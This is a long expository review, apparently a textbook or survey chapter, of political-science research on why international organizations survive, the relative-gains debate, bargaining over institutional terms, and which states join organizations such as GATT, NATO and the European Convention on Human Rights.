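Most evidence on survival comes from formal organizations, because they leave a record of when they began and ended. The political scientist Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted 561 of them, each with at least three member states and a permanent headquarters or secretariat. According to Debre and Dijkstra, who cite her figures, 218 of these organizations, or 39 percent, have ceased to exist since 1815. Those that ended lasted 23 years on average, but this is not the typical lifespan for the whole group, because it leaves out organizations that are still running. Of the 24 founded before 1900, eleven were still operating in 2015.

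International organizations have ended in waves, with about 29 percent of existing ones ending in the 1940s, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's later study of the years 1815 to 2016, *What Kills International Organizations?*, found that outside shocks were a leading factor in their ending. Organizations with technical tasks survived better than those concerned with security. Many of the oldest survivors, such as the Universal Postal Union, deal with coordination problems, in which members have little reason to cheat, so their survival is weak evidence that institutions can keep states cooperating when their interests partly conflict.

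Cooperation often continued after an organization ended. Of the 218, 61 were replaced by a successor and another 40 merged with or joined an existing body. Dijkstra et al. (2023), in *Governance abhors a vacuum*, examined 26 major organizations that had closed and found that 21 had passed on legal arrangements, institutional features or assets to other bodies. The International Refugee Organization, for example, influenced the design of the UN refugee agency that followed it. These cases support the second half of Keohane's claim. They fit less well with his expectation that institutions will "evolve rather than to die", since states often preferred to create a new organization, even if they reused parts of the old one.

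Debre and Dijkstra studied a sample of 150 organizations from 1815 to 2014 to find out which are best protected. They distinguished between organizations that died outright, those that states replaced and those that other bodies absorbed. Only the size of the secretariat had a significant effect on outright death, which was less likely for organizations with larger staffs. Wars between members, economic crises, changes in domestic politics and treaty clauses that make an organization easier to adapt had no significant effect.

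This result may be compatible with Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's emphasis on outside shocks, although the two seem to conflict. Shocks could explain why many organizations die in the same decade, while staff size helps explain which ones. The sample is also fairly small. At the general rate of 39 percent, it would contain about 58 failures, divided among three kinds, so the study could easily miss a real effect of war or economic crisis. It is also uncertain whether large staffs keep organizations alive. Powerful states may give more staff to the organizations they already intend to keep, and Debre and Dijkstra left this question open.

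Debre and Dijkstra's results on replacement bear more directly on sunk costs. States were more likely to replace organizations with weakly developed institutions and those whose members wanted different things. Debre and Dijkstra had expected the first result because a highly developed organization is expensive to rebuild. They pointed out that this reasoning does not apply when members want no successor. The Warsaw Pact had been costly to build, but its members had no reason to worry about the cost of replacing it once they no longer wanted the alliance.

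### Whether survival shows that states value an institution

An organization can also survive without doing much. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 international economic organizations between 1948 and 2013. She counted an organization as alive in a given year if it held at least one meeting and its members traded with one another at least as much as a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, their distance apart and their historical ties. She called it a zombie if it was still active but its members traded less than predicted, and dead if a reference yearbook listed it as inactive or did not list it at all.

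By this measure, about 52 percent were alive, 38 percent were zombies and 10 percent were dead. Organizations could move between categories from year to year, so zombie status was not necessarily permanent. The Arab Maghreb Union, for instance, stopped holding full meetings in 1994 and resumed them in 2012.

The trade measure is also crude. Members may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to the organization, which would make an idle organization look active. The measure also misses useful work outside trade. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, achieved little in trade but became an important peacekeeping body after 1990. Gray checked for such changes of purpose, and her main results stayed largely the same. Still, the 38 percent figure is best understood as the share of organizations that met without reaching a modest trade target.

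Gray found that organizations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats could act independently and were in cities where capable people wanted to work. She measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that the US State Department gives its staff for hardship posts. This ranged from nothing in Brussels to 50 percent in Freetown, the home of the Mano River Union, a largely inactive West African body. The measure is indirect, and there are exceptions. The supplement for Jakarta was 25 percent, yet she counted ASEAN, the Southeast Asian organization based there, as alive.

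If a third or more of economic organizations can continue without achieving their main purpose, survival alone is weak evidence that states value them. Gray cites the economist Peter Bernholz, who argued that failed organizations may persist because their employees want to keep their jobs or because closing them is politically difficult. An inactive organization also costs its members little, so a finance ministry may save too little by ending its contribution to justify the effort of persuading the other members to close the organization.

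Keohane's explanation and this simpler one both predict that organizations will last, but they predict different behavior from members. Governments that value an institution would keep funding and staffing it, while those that keep it only because closing it is troublesome would let its budget shrink and leave its posts unfilled. Something like this neglect happened at the Caribbean trade organization CARICOM. A review it commissioned in 2012 found that the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts and relied on a core of committed staff, many of them past retirement age.

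A count of closures will miss much of the damage of recent years, because an organization can lose money, members and influence for a long time before it closes, if it closes at all. Dijkstra, von Allwörden and colleagues (2025) write in *The Survival of International Organizations* that many organizations have struggled over the past decade because of populism, the Trump presidency and more assertive emerging powers. A member's departure also doesn't reliably predict what will happen to an organization. Borzyskowski and Vabulas found in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* that some kinds of withdrawal can hasten an organization's death, while the exit of a regional hegemon can lead to reform.

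In a policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray proposes comparing an organization's meetings and activities with its own past record to tell a temporary setback from lasting decline. This comparison is more informative than checking whether the organization still exists, but it works poorly for institutions that states keep as insurance. For example, the International Energy Agency's oil-sharing scheme has little to do when supplies are plentiful, but its members may value it just as much then. Whether they maintain the oil reserves on which the scheme depends would be better evidence of how much they value it.

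## Why states with shared interests may still fail to agree

The invented examples so far have assumed that states share an institution's savings equally and do not care how much the others gain. The American Realist Joseph Grieco rejected the second assumption. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco (1988) argued that a state may turn down an agreement that would benefit it greatly because its partner would benefit more. With no government above states, a partner may later become an enemy, so Grieco expected states to worry about falling behind even as they grew richer.

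### Relative gains

Grieco put the idea into a formula for what an agreement is worth to a state:

*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

Here *V* is the state's own gain, *W* is its partner's gain, and *k* measures how sensitive the state is to the gap between the two gains. If *k* is zero, the state cares only about its own gain. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies, and that it is higher between adversaries and where states can easily turn their gains into power.

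If a state would gain 5 units from an agreement and its partner 8, the gap is 3. At *k* = 1, the state values the agreement at 5 − (1 × 3) = 2 and joins. At *k* = 2, it values the agreement at 5 − (2 × 3) = −1 and refuses, even though it gives up 5 units.

A small change in the division would make this agreement acceptable to the reluctant state. If the partner hands over half a unit, the gains become 5.5 and 7.5, and the agreement is worth 1.5 to the reluctant state even at *k* = 2. If both states are this sensitive, they can agree on any division of the 13 units that gives each at least 5.2. As *k* rises, the acceptable range shrinks toward an even split but never disappears. Concern about relative gains should therefore hinder agreement most where states cannot adjust the division, and institutions that make side-payments easier should still be useful. Keohane and Martin (1995) added in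 *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* that institutions can reassure states about uneven gains by providing information, such as what alliance members spend on their forces.

Grieco's formula also ignores what happens if the state refuses. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, pointed out that a state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains far more from the alliance than it does. In the example with *k* = 2, the state should accept an agreement worth −1 if staying out would leave it at −4. Lieshout also showed that the formula is less strict than Grieco's description. Grieco wrote that a state will decline to join if it expects its partner to gain more. But if the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and *k* is 0.7, the formula gives 0.5, so the state joins.

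There is fairly good evidence that governments care about such gaps. In *The False Promise of International Institutions*, Mearsheimer (1994) cited three studies of economic relations among the advanced industrial countries, most of them allies. Krasner found that governments negotiating over international communications worried little about cheating and a great deal about who gained. Grieco found much the same when the United States and the European Community tried to carry out GATT agreements on non-tariff trade barriers. Mastanduno found that concern about Japan's gains influenced American policy on fighter aircraft, satellites and high-definition television.

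The reason for this concern is less clear. The political scientist Robert Powell doubted that fear for survival could explain how the United States and the European Community bargained over trade, and Mearsheimer, although a Realist, agreed. Governments may instead have wanted their firms to get ahead of foreign competitors. If so, the studies support Grieco's formula but not his explanation.

### When the gap matters

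Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) found that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation when there are only two states, and can even create a prisoner's dilemma where there was none. For example, two governments might both most prefer to disarm together. Each gets 4 if both disarm, 3 if it alone stays armed, 2 if both stay armed and 1 if it alone disarms. Neither has a reason to cheat if it trusts the other to disarm. But if each state values its lead over the other as much as its own payoff (*k* = 1), staying armed while the other disarms is worth 5, its payoff of 3 plus its lead of 2. Disarming together is still worth only 4, so each is tempted to cheat.

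The effect weakens as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses an uneven bargain with one partner may fall behind all the others. Suppose a state compares its gain with the average gain of its rivals. With one rival and *k* = 2, an agreement that gave the state 5 and the rival 8 was worth −1 to the state. If three more rivals gain nothing from the agreement, the average rival gains only 2, so the state is ahead of the average and the agreement is worth 11 to it. Having more states also makes it easier to find allies against a partner that has grown too strong.

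In the exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco argued that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the Realist argument. Snidal assumed, for example, that partners share their gains equally, which removes much of the gap that the model was supposed to study. Keohane and Martin also claimed more for Snidal's result than he did. They took him to have shown that relative gains are unlikely to matter much among more than two states, but he had conceded that they could matter when states are few or very unequal. If only one rival is strong enough to threaten a state, the existence of some 190 weaker countries does little to reduce that state's concern about the rival's gains.

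Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) attributes states' concern about gaining less than a partner to their circumstances. In his model, states ultimately want only to do well for themselves, but they have to worry about a partner's lead if the partner could use it to attack them. Whether the partner would attack depends on how much it would lose by fighting.

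For example, a rival might hold half of a disputed 100 units and have an even chance of winning all of them in a war. If an uneven agreement raises that chance to 53 percent, the rival would get 53 units on average from war, minus its losses from fighting, and 50 from peace. It will attack only if those losses are less than 3 units. If they would be 20, its partner in the agreement can safely ignore the uneven gains.

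The cost of deterrence makes peace more fragile than this suggests. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation Conflict and the Costs of Anarchy*, showed that arming to deter an attack makes the status quo less attractive to a state, which gives other states more reason to fear it. If the rival in the example has to spend 5 units on arms for as long as peace lasts, but could stop after a victory, peace is worth only 45 to it, and it will attack if fighting costs less than 8.

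Mearsheimer replied that the conditions Snidal and Powell described are rare. Great powers have usually been few and unequal, and although nuclear weapons made it extremely dangerous to attack, the superpowers still competed intensely during the Cold War. He also complained that neither scholar gave historical examples. These are fair criticisms of how widely the two models apply, but they don't show that the logic is wrong, and Mearsheimer accepted that rivals sometimes reach agreements that roughly match the distribution of power.

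Grieco's argument predicts that a state will refuse a profitable agreement with a dangerous rival but accept the same terms from an ally, and that it may prefer a smaller gain if the division is more even. Keohane's account predicts neither. To test these predictions, researchers need to estimate *k*, the state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, before the state decides, for instance from its military rivalry with the partner. Otherwise they can explain any refusal by saying that *k* must have been high.

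### Whether institutions only reflect power

Mearsheimer objected more broadly that the strongest states create institutions to keep or increase their share of world power, and that institutions have "no independent effect on state behavior". His main example was NATO. He accepted that it helped prevent a third world war, but saw it as an American tool for managing the Soviet threat and credited the peace to the balance of power behind it.

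Keohane and Martin asked why governments would spend money and stake their reputations on institutions that made no difference. Mearsheimer's explanation was that American policymakers found Realism distasteful and preferred a more hopeful theory. Keohane and Martin thought this fitted badly with Realism's own assumption that states act rationally. Ruggie (1995) added that American leaders after 1945 had institutional aims of their own, which they pursued in the United Nations, NATO and European unification despite opposition from Realists at home.

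A stronger Realist answer is that states fund institutions for the same reason they fund armies, because both are useful instruments of power. But an instrument is useful only if it has some effect, so the disagreement is about whether states with the same power and interests would behave differently without the institution. Keohane and Martin claimed only that they sometimes would.

Mearsheimer disagreed with Keohane and Martin about the Falklands War of 1982, when Britain wanted the other members of the European Community to keep their economic sanctions on Argentina after the fighting began. Martin had found that Britain won their support by making concessions on the Community's budget and farm policy. Mearsheimer objected that the bargain required no great sacrifice, that the governments could have struck it without the Community, and that the United States helped Britain without being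 a member. Keohane and Martin replied that American support came only after war had broken out, and that Japan did little, and later still. The difference in timing is weak evidence that the Community mattered, since Britain's neighbours may have had other reasons to act quickly. The link to the budget is stronger evidence, because states without a common budget could not have traded concessions over it.

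Mearsheimer's predictions fared badly. In 1990 he expected the United States to leave Europe and NATO to fall apart if the Soviet threat disappeared, and he thought the European Community would probably weaken. Instead, the Community became part of the European Union, which admitted Austria, Finland and Sweden in 1995, and NATO was preparing to admit countries from the former Soviet bloc. By then he accepted that NATO might survive by adapting to the new distribution of power. That claim is more plausible, but it is hard to think of an outcome that would contradict it.

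Mearsheimer's view, like Susan Strange's, implies that rules will change soon after power shifts, whereas Keohane expects a delay. Keohane and Martin therefore proposed looking for cases in which power changed quickly while an institution stayed much the same, or in which regions with different institutions went through the same shift in power.

### Who chooses among efficient outcomes

Power can also matter in a way that Keohane's theory allows for but does not explain. States often prefer any of several agreements to none, but disagree about which to choose. For instance, two states may need compatible communications equipment. Under one technical standard, state A gains 6 units a year and state B gains 4. Under another, the figures are reversed, and without a common standard neither gains anything. Each state wants the standard that favours it, though neither has a reason to cheat once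 they have chosen.

Two states may both gain from sharing a technical standard, yet each may prefer its own. Krasner studied such conflicts in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). Both standards lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no state can do better without another doing worse. Keohane's theory is about how institutions help states reach the frontier, while Krasner asked which point on it they reach. He argued that strong states can decide who takes part, set the order of moves, or use threats and rewards to change what the others stand to gain. If state A can adopt its own standard first and make the decision irreversible, state B's best option is to follow.

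In Krasner's cases, powerful states mostly broadcast by radio or observed other countries by satellite when they could do so without anyone's consent, and no strong regime developed. Radio frequencies and telecommunications required more cooperation because other states could interfere with signals or refuse connections. The rules in these two areas changed as weaker states gained bargaining power.

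Mearsheimer counted this study as evidence about relative gains, but state B may want the second standard simply because 6 is more than 4, regardless of what A gets. Miller (2024) argued in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* that the contrast between absolute and relative gains obscures such cases, because the division of a good is always relative. If China keeps what it already holds in a dispute with India, India gets less than it wanted, even if goodwill follows.

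Keohane later admitted that he "did make a major mistake by underemphasizing distributive issues". He and Martin argued that conflict over how to divide the gains can make institutions more valuable, because an institution can make one outcome stand out enough that every government expects the others to accept it. This could help many states settle on a standard when no single state can impose one. Their argument does not explain why one standard stands out rather than another. Krasner's argument implies that the rules will favour the states with the most bargaining power, while Keohane's implies only that states will want rules.

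### Joining because the old situation has gone

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber argued that a state may rationally join an institution that leaves it worse off than it was before the institution existed. Suppose three states each receive 10 units a year from trade. A and B then sign an agreement that raises their benefits to 12 each but draws business away from C, whose benefits fall to 6. C would get 8 by joining, so joining is now its best choice, although it would rather have kept its original 10.

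A strong state can worsen another's alternatives on purpose, as in the earlier example of British weakness after the Second World War. Gruber argues that two states can also worsen a third's alternatives without threatening it or even thinking about it. He applied this argument to European monetary cooperation and to Mexico, which sought a trade agreement with the United States after Canada had signed one. Mexico is a debatable case because its government was already opening the economy for its own reasons.

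Keohane held that an agreement must leave every essential member better off than it would be without one. C's decision meets this test against a baseline of 6 but not against a baseline of 10. Gruber's argument therefore implies that some members will stay in an institution, and even keep its rules, though they would be glad to see it abolished. The best evidence would be what their governments wanted before the others went ahead.

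### Why a leading state may limit itself

G. John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) examines the settlements that followed the major wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945 to explain why a victorious state would accept limits on its own power. Ikenberry argues that a leading state knows its advantage will not last. If it accepts rules while it is strong, weaker states have less reason to fear that it will dominate or abandon them, so it needs less coercion to win their support. It may also preserve an order that suits it after its power has declined.

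In a hypothetical case, a leading state could seize 70 units of benefit now but only 40 after its power declines, while common rules would give it 60 now and 55 later. Its total would be 115 units with the rules and 110 without them. But if its government values later benefits at only half their amount, accepting the rules is worth 87.5 and seizing what it can is worth 90. Self-restraint therefore makes sense only for a government that cares enough about the future and expects its power to decline.

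Weaker states must also believe that the leading state will follow the rules. Ikenberry, like Keohane, thought open governments were easier to trust, and he added that foreign governments can lobby a democracy's officials. Still, no rule can stop a very powerful state from abandoning its commitments, and each time it does, other states trust its next promise less. Realists can fairly object that Ikenberry assumes institutions will continue to bind states after power has shifted, which they deny.

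Ikenberry's account predicts that a leading state will offer to restrain itself mainly just after a great victory, when its lead is large and it has an international order to build. Keohane's theory links demand for institutions to the density of issues, which need not change at such moments.

### How a long future delays agreement

Ikenberry's leading state accepts limits because it values the future. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), James Fearon showed that valuing the future can also prevent agreement. In his model, states first bargain over terms and then enforce them. A long future helps with enforcement because a state that cheats has more to lose from retaliation, but it also gives states more reason to hold out for better terms.

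In the example of the two technical standards, each state gets 6 units a year under the standard it prefers, 4 under the other and nothing until they agree. A government can give in now, or wait a year in the hope that the other side gives in first. If it waits, it loses the 4 units it would have received that year. If the other side then gives in, the government gains 2 extra units in every later year. A longer agreement therefore increases the possible gain from waiting without increasing the loss.

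Let *d* be the weight a government gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's, and *p* the chance that the other side gives in during the year. If the government would itself give in after a year without success, waiting is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 2(1 − *d*)/*d*. At *d* = 0.6, this threshold is above 1, so waiting is never worthwhile. At *d* = 0.9, a 23 percent chance is enough, and at *d* = 0.99, little more than 2 percent is enough. The other government can make the same calculation, so both may hold out for years even though the delay hurts both.

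An institution that states expect to last should therefore be easier to enforce but harder to negotiate. The durability that makes old institutions valuable also gives governments more reason to fight over the terms of a new one. Governments may agree quickly on rules that nobody expects to survive, because the terms hardly matter.

States can sometimes avoid this problem. If the state that gets its preferred standard pays the other 1 unit a year, both receive 5 and neither has a reason to hold out. They could also agree for a short period and then renegotiate, but this weakens the threat of future retaliation that makes the agreement enforceable. States also have less reason to wait when delay does more harm, for example because a shared fishery is collapsing.

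Fearon predicts the longest delays where states expect the rules to matter for a long time. Keohane predicts strong demand for institutions in many of the same cases. Both can be right, since states may badly want an institution and still fail to agree on its terms. But they differ on why talks such as those on the Law of the Sea, which lasted from 1973 to 1982, take so long. Keohane blamed the number of linked issues, while Fearon's argument suggests that governments held out because the rules might last for generations. If Fearon is right, states should reach temporary agreements on equally complicated subjects much faster.

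### When dense networks become weapons

These objections all accept that interdependence gives states some reason to cooperate, but Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) that it can also give them a reason to withdraw. Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, because each new user gains most by connecting where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor what passes through it or cut off an opponent.

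SWIFT is a Belgian-based company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT data to trace the financing of terrorism. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure, leaving Iran with few good ways to receive money for its oil. American export controls on advanced chips use a similar advantage in a supply chain.

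Keohane measures density by how many issues states share and how closely these are linked. His measure leaves out who controls the links, so two equally dense fields may produce opposite results. Density should increase the demand for common rules, as he expected, where no state can easily cut off the others. But if a rival controls the hub, Farrell and Newman's argument implies that vulnerable states will accept economic losses to become less dependent. Russia began building its own payment messaging system after threats to exclude it from SWIFT in 2014, and China opened a cross-border payment system in 2015.

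Such alternatives are expensive and of limited use while most banks remain on the old network, so many states will depend on it for a long time. They may seek rules that restrict how a state can use the hubs it controls. The controlling state has little reason to accept such rules while other states cannot leave. But if enough users leave, it loses both the hub's profits and the power to coerce others through it, so a credible threat to leave can give it a reason to accept limits.

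## Which states join

A state may have several reasons to want an institution and several to refuse one. To find out which reasons matter most, political scientists have compared the states that joined with those that could have joined but did not.

Many of these studies use data from the Correlates of War project, whose *Intergovernmental Organizations (v3)* lists which states belonged to which formal organizations in each year from 1816 to 2014. *Tracking organizations in the world* (Pevehouse et al., 2020) also arranges the data by pairs of states, so researchers can check whether allies or trading partners tend to join the same organizations.

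Memberships have multiplied over these two centuries, partly because there are more organizations and more states to join them. The project counts 23 independent states in 1816 and 195 in the 2010s. Of the organizations Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counted, 343 were still operating. This growth is therefore poor evidence that the typical government values institutions more than it used to. A comparison of states that could join the same organizations would be better evidence.

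### Trade ties and alliances

Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, made this comparison for 231 economic organizations between 1949 and 2014. They left out organizations that admit any state that applies and, for each state, regional bodies outside its region. This left about 571,000 combinations of state, organization and year, and the state was a member in 37 percent of them.

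States tended to join organizations whose members they traded with heavily, as Keohane's theory implies. Alliances also mattered, even though these organizations deal with economic issues. On average, a state had formal alliances with 15 percent of an organization's members. Raising this share to 42 percent increased the estimated probability of membership by about 6 percentage points, with trade and other factors held constant. An alliance with the member that had the largest economy increased the probability by 12 points.

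In most of these cases, the state's membership did not change that year. Nearly 200,000 are years in which an existing member stayed, and only about 250 are years in which a member left. When Davis and Pratt looked only at entry, both trade and alliances still predicted which states joined, among founders as well as later members. Alliances did not significantly predict which states left.

Allies may also share a language, a region or a way of governing, any of which could lead them to the same organizations. To reduce this problem, Davis and Pratt examined 68 states that gained or lost at least ten allies in one year, as Turkey did when it joined NATO in 1952. Over the next five years, a state's odds of entering an organization were about 50 percent higher if its new allies were members, and about 65 percent lower if the allies it had lost were members. This is stronger evidence than the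 general correlation, but a revolution or the collapse of a bloc can change a country's alliances and its economic policy at the same time.

There is less evidence on whether existing shared memberships lead to new ones. In *Network Dynamics and the Evolution of International Cooperation* (2013), Brandon Kinne found that states were more likely to cooperate with partners they were connected to through earlier agreements. This is what Keohane's claim predicts, although friendship between two governments might explain both the earlier and the later agreements.

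### Applicants and gatekeepers

Joining an international institution usually requires a state to apply and the members to admit it, so a membership list cannot show why a state is missing. Suppose one state has a 90 percent chance of applying and a 30 percent chance of admission if it does, while another has a 30 percent chance of applying and a 90 percent chance of admission. Both have a 27 percent chance of becoming members, but if they remain outside, the first was probably rejected and the second probably never applied.

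GATT's archives record when each state asked to join, so researchers can separate a state's decision to apply from the members' decision to admit it. *Joining the Club* (Davis and Wilf 2017) uses these records to study how long states took to apply between 1948 and 2014, and how long their negotiations then lasted. An applicant usually had to negotiate with a working party that any member could join. GATT had no fixed economic conditions for entry, so members could demand more of some applicants than of others. Until 1994, former colonies of members could enter without negotiating, and 64 countries did so.

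Davis and Wilf estimated how much each characteristic of a state affected its chance of applying in a given year if it had not already applied. Each additional ally inside the regime raised this chance by about 6 percent, so five more allies raised it by about 35 percent. Democracies and states that voted more often with the United States in the UN General Assembly also applied sooner. Both characteristics were associated with shorter negotiations as well, though the result for democracy was weaker.

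By contrast, the share of a state's trade that was with GATT members had no significant effect on when it applied or how long it negotiated. Davis and Wilf concluded that political ties determined who joined more than gains from trade did.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A state that already trades heavily with members has much to protect by joining, but a state that trades little with them because it faces high tariffs may have even more to gain. If both motives operate, their effects could cancel out in the estimate. The effect of democracy is also ambiguous. Democracies may have shared foreign policy interests with the leading members, or their voters may have wanted cheaper imports. Larger economies also applied sooner, which their interest in foreign markets could easily explain.

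Politics also seems to have affected when states applied more than whether they applied. Of the 144 countries in the broadest version of the analysis, 137 had applied by 2014. Few had reason to stay out permanently, whatever their alliances. This fits Keohane's theory better than the differences in timing do.

One result supports the second half of his claim. Davis and Wilf found that the more of a state's trade took place under preferential trade agreements, the sooner it applied to GATT. They had expected states with such agreements to apply later, reasoning that these states had less need of GATT. Experience with one trade institution may have made it easier to join another.

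### International organizations as clubs

Christina Davis, who worked on both studies, developed a broader theory in her book *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023). She argues that governments favour fellow members that share their view of international security, much as members of a golf club care who else belongs as well as how good the course is. Governments write vague admission rules so that they can let in friends on easy terms and make rivals wait.

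Her examples include Turkey, which became a founding member of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 1961 although it could contribute little to economic coordination. The United States also persuaded other GATT members to admit Japan without requiring it to remove substantial trade barriers. If members had cared only about gains from trade, they would probably have demanded more from Japan.

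To estimate how often security outweighs economics, Davis and Pratt used a mixture model, a statistical method that calculates how likely each case is to have come from each of two models. One model predicts membership from alliances and the other from trade, with the same additional factors in both. Added up, the probabilities assigned 44 percent of the cases to the alliance model and 56 percent to the trade model. When they measured ties only with the largest economy in each organization, the alliance model's share rose to 56 percent.

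The 44 percent figure includes all the years in which states stayed in or out, so it is not the share of applications that security decided. It also depends on using only two models. A government that joined to bind its successors, or because its neighbours had joined, would still have to count toward one of them.

An alliance is itself an institution, and Keohane expected partners' experience in one institution to make new agreements easier. Davis agrees that alliances provide information about reliability and let governments trade economic favours for military ones. Keohane's account may therefore explain part of the alliance effect.

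The two accounts differ most clearly over the terms of entry. A government that trusts an ally because of its record should still want it to follow the rules, since the gains come from compliance, whereas a government that uses membership to reward an ally should be willing to waive the rules. Japan's entry into GATT fits the second description. The functional account explains why the benefits of membership are valuable, but Davis better explains why some states receive them early and on easier terms.

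Her account also appears to fit some fields better than others. Davis and Pratt found that the effect of alliances was more than twice as large in security organizations as in economic ones, and smallest in environmental ones. They reasoned that an organization that restricts pollution for everyone's benefit has few favours for allies.

### The design of membership rules

If Davis is right, founders write vague admission rules so that they can discriminate. Two decades earlier, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) had proposed a different explanation in *Rational Design*. They treated the features of an institution as deliberate responses to particular obstacles to cooperation, and distinguished five dimensions on which institutions differ.

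| Dimension | What the founders decide | Contrasting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Who may belong | The World Health Organization seeks nearly all states; the G8 was restricted |
| Scope | Which issues the institution covers | The UN covers many; OPEC deals with oil |
| Centralization | Which tasks a central body performs | The International Monetary Fund negotiates policies with members; Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation mainly organizes meetings and collects information |
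| Control | Who makes the decisions | Most bodies give members equal votes; the Fund gives large members more |
| Flexibility | How the rules cope with change | The World Trade Organization lets members alter obligations in unusual circumstances; the Outer Space Treaty is rigid |

The project produced sixteen conjectures about when states choose each feature, and the contributors to a journal issue tested them in eight studies. Three of the conjectures concern membership. The first is that states restrict membership when they are tempted to cheat, to keep cheats out. The second is that they restrict it when they are unsure what other states want, because demanding conditions reveal which applicants are serious. The third is that they widen it when they disagree over how to divide the gains, because more members make more trades possible.

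The conjecture about cheating failed in all three studies that examined it. Koremenos and colleagues gave the example of German factories that pollute a river flowing into the Netherlands. An agreement that excluded Germany would not help the Dutch, who need Germany to join and may have to pay it to stop the pollution. Institutions also rarely expel members, so the threat of expulsion seldom deters a member from cheating. Davis later found the same pattern in the charters of 322 organizations, few of which required applicants to pass a review against objective standards.

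The other two membership conjectures were better supported, although not always for the expected reason. Treaties on prisoners of war, for example, benefited from wide membership because joining signalled that a state accepted a common standard of treatment, not because additional members made more trades possible.

Across all the conjectures, almost 70 percent of the findings were strongly positive and about 11 percent strongly negative. Contributors examined only the conjectures most relevant to their cases, so these figures are not an ordinary success rate. The results for uncertainty were the strongest, with support in 13 of 14 tests. They fit Keohane's emphasis on information, but the project assumed that states know the possible outcomes and their odds. The political scientist Alexander Wendt objected that states sometimes cannot list the possible outcomes, and Koremenos and colleagues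 accepted the criticism.

### Binding the next government

Some governments join an institution because they fear what their successors might do. *The Origins of Human Rights Regimes* (Moravcsik, 2000) examines the negotiations over the European Convention on Human Rights, which governments signed in 1950. Newer democracies such as Italy and West Germany supported a court with compulsory powers, while Britain resisted one. This is evidence against the view that powerful democracies imposed human rights rules on others, because in that case Britain and its established democratic neighbours should have pressed for strong enforcement.

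Moravcsik attributed this to what each government expected to happen at home. Leaders of a new democracy may fear that extremists will take power and dismantle it. They give up some of their own freedom to an international court in order to restrict a future government. An established democracy would lose the same freedom but faces less of this danger.

The lock-in motive depends little on interdependence between states. Italy's treatment of its own citizens does little direct harm to Norway, so Keohane's theory gives no strong reason to expect a joint court. Lock-in can therefore lead states to want institutions even where issue density is low.

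Edward Mansfield and Jon Pevehouse extended the argument in *Democratization and International Organizations* (2006). They reasoned that leaders of democratizing states struggle to convince others that reform will last, and that membership makes their promises more credible. In data from 1965 to 2000, they found that democratization made states more likely to join organizations. But Davis and Wilf included Mansfield and Pevehouse's measure in their study of GATT and found no significant effect. They pointed to Paul Poast and Johannes Urpelainen's finding that democratizing states tend to form new organizations instead of joining existing ones. This could reconcile the results, and it suggests that established institutions do not always suit the states that most want to make their promises credible.

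Lock-in also has limits, because a government that has seized power can leave. Greece ratified the European convention before army officers took over in 1967. The officers withdrew in 1969, when the Council of Europe was preparing to act against them for torture and other abuses. Membership did not prevent the coup, but it increased the diplomatic damage the officers suffered for their abuses.

### Ratification in the United States

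Domestic rules can also keep a state out of an institution that its government wants to join. The US Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds vote, so 34 of its 100 senators can block one. In 2012, the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities failed in the Senate despite a vote of 61 to 38 in favor. The North American Free Trade Agreement passed the Senate by the same margin in 1993 because Congress handled it as ordinary legislation, which needs only a simple majority in each house.

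Judith Kelley and Pevehouse argued in *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (2015) that American delays over treaties depend on more than the likely vote count. A treaty takes up hearings, debating time and political favours that the president and Senate leaders could use to pass other legislation. A president may therefore hold back a treaty that would probably win, a view supported by the paper's statistical analysis of American treaties. The theory implies that a president with strong Senate support will not necessarily submit more treaties, because that support also offers the best chance of passing domestic laws.

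The Law of the Sea convention illustrates both obstacles. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 17 votes to 4 in 2007, but the Senate leadership never scheduled a vote of the full chamber. A shortage of time or political will could explain the delay in 2007. By July 2012, the two-thirds rule was enough to explain it, because 34 senators had declared their opposition and could defeat the convention.

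American absence from a treaty is therefore weak evidence that the United States does not value the treaty. Presidents can avoid the Senate by joining on their own authority, as Barack Obama did with the Paris Agreement in 2016, but the next president can reverse the decision just as easily. The Senate's two-thirds rule helps explain why the United States joins fewer treaties than its allies, but because the rule has not changed since 1789, it cannot by itself explain why American policy changes from one administration to the next.

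### China as a joiner and founder

The People's Republic of China, by contrast, joined more organizations after it took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971. According to the political scientist Samuel Kim, its memberships of intergovernmental organizations rose from 21 in 1977 to about 50 in 1997. Alastair Iain Johnston, a scholar of Chinese foreign policy, found that by the 1990s China belonged to more organizations than expected for its level of economic development.

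Keohane's theory can readily explain much of this increase, including China's pursuit of membership in the World Trade Organization, by the growth of trade. Johnston's *Social States* (2008) focused on security, where the economic explanation is weaker. He argued that Chinese diplomats first copied the procedures of other members, and that some later came to share those members' views. China also accepted some limits on its weapons because it did not want to stand alone against a large majority. In his account, institutions changed China's conduct through social pressure as well as material rewards.

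Such pressure works mainly on states that already take part, so it explains China's later behaviour better than its decision to join. The mixture model offers some evidence about that decision. Davis and Pratt found that geopolitics mattered less in China's membership choices after the country began to open up in the 1970s, though still more than in US choices.

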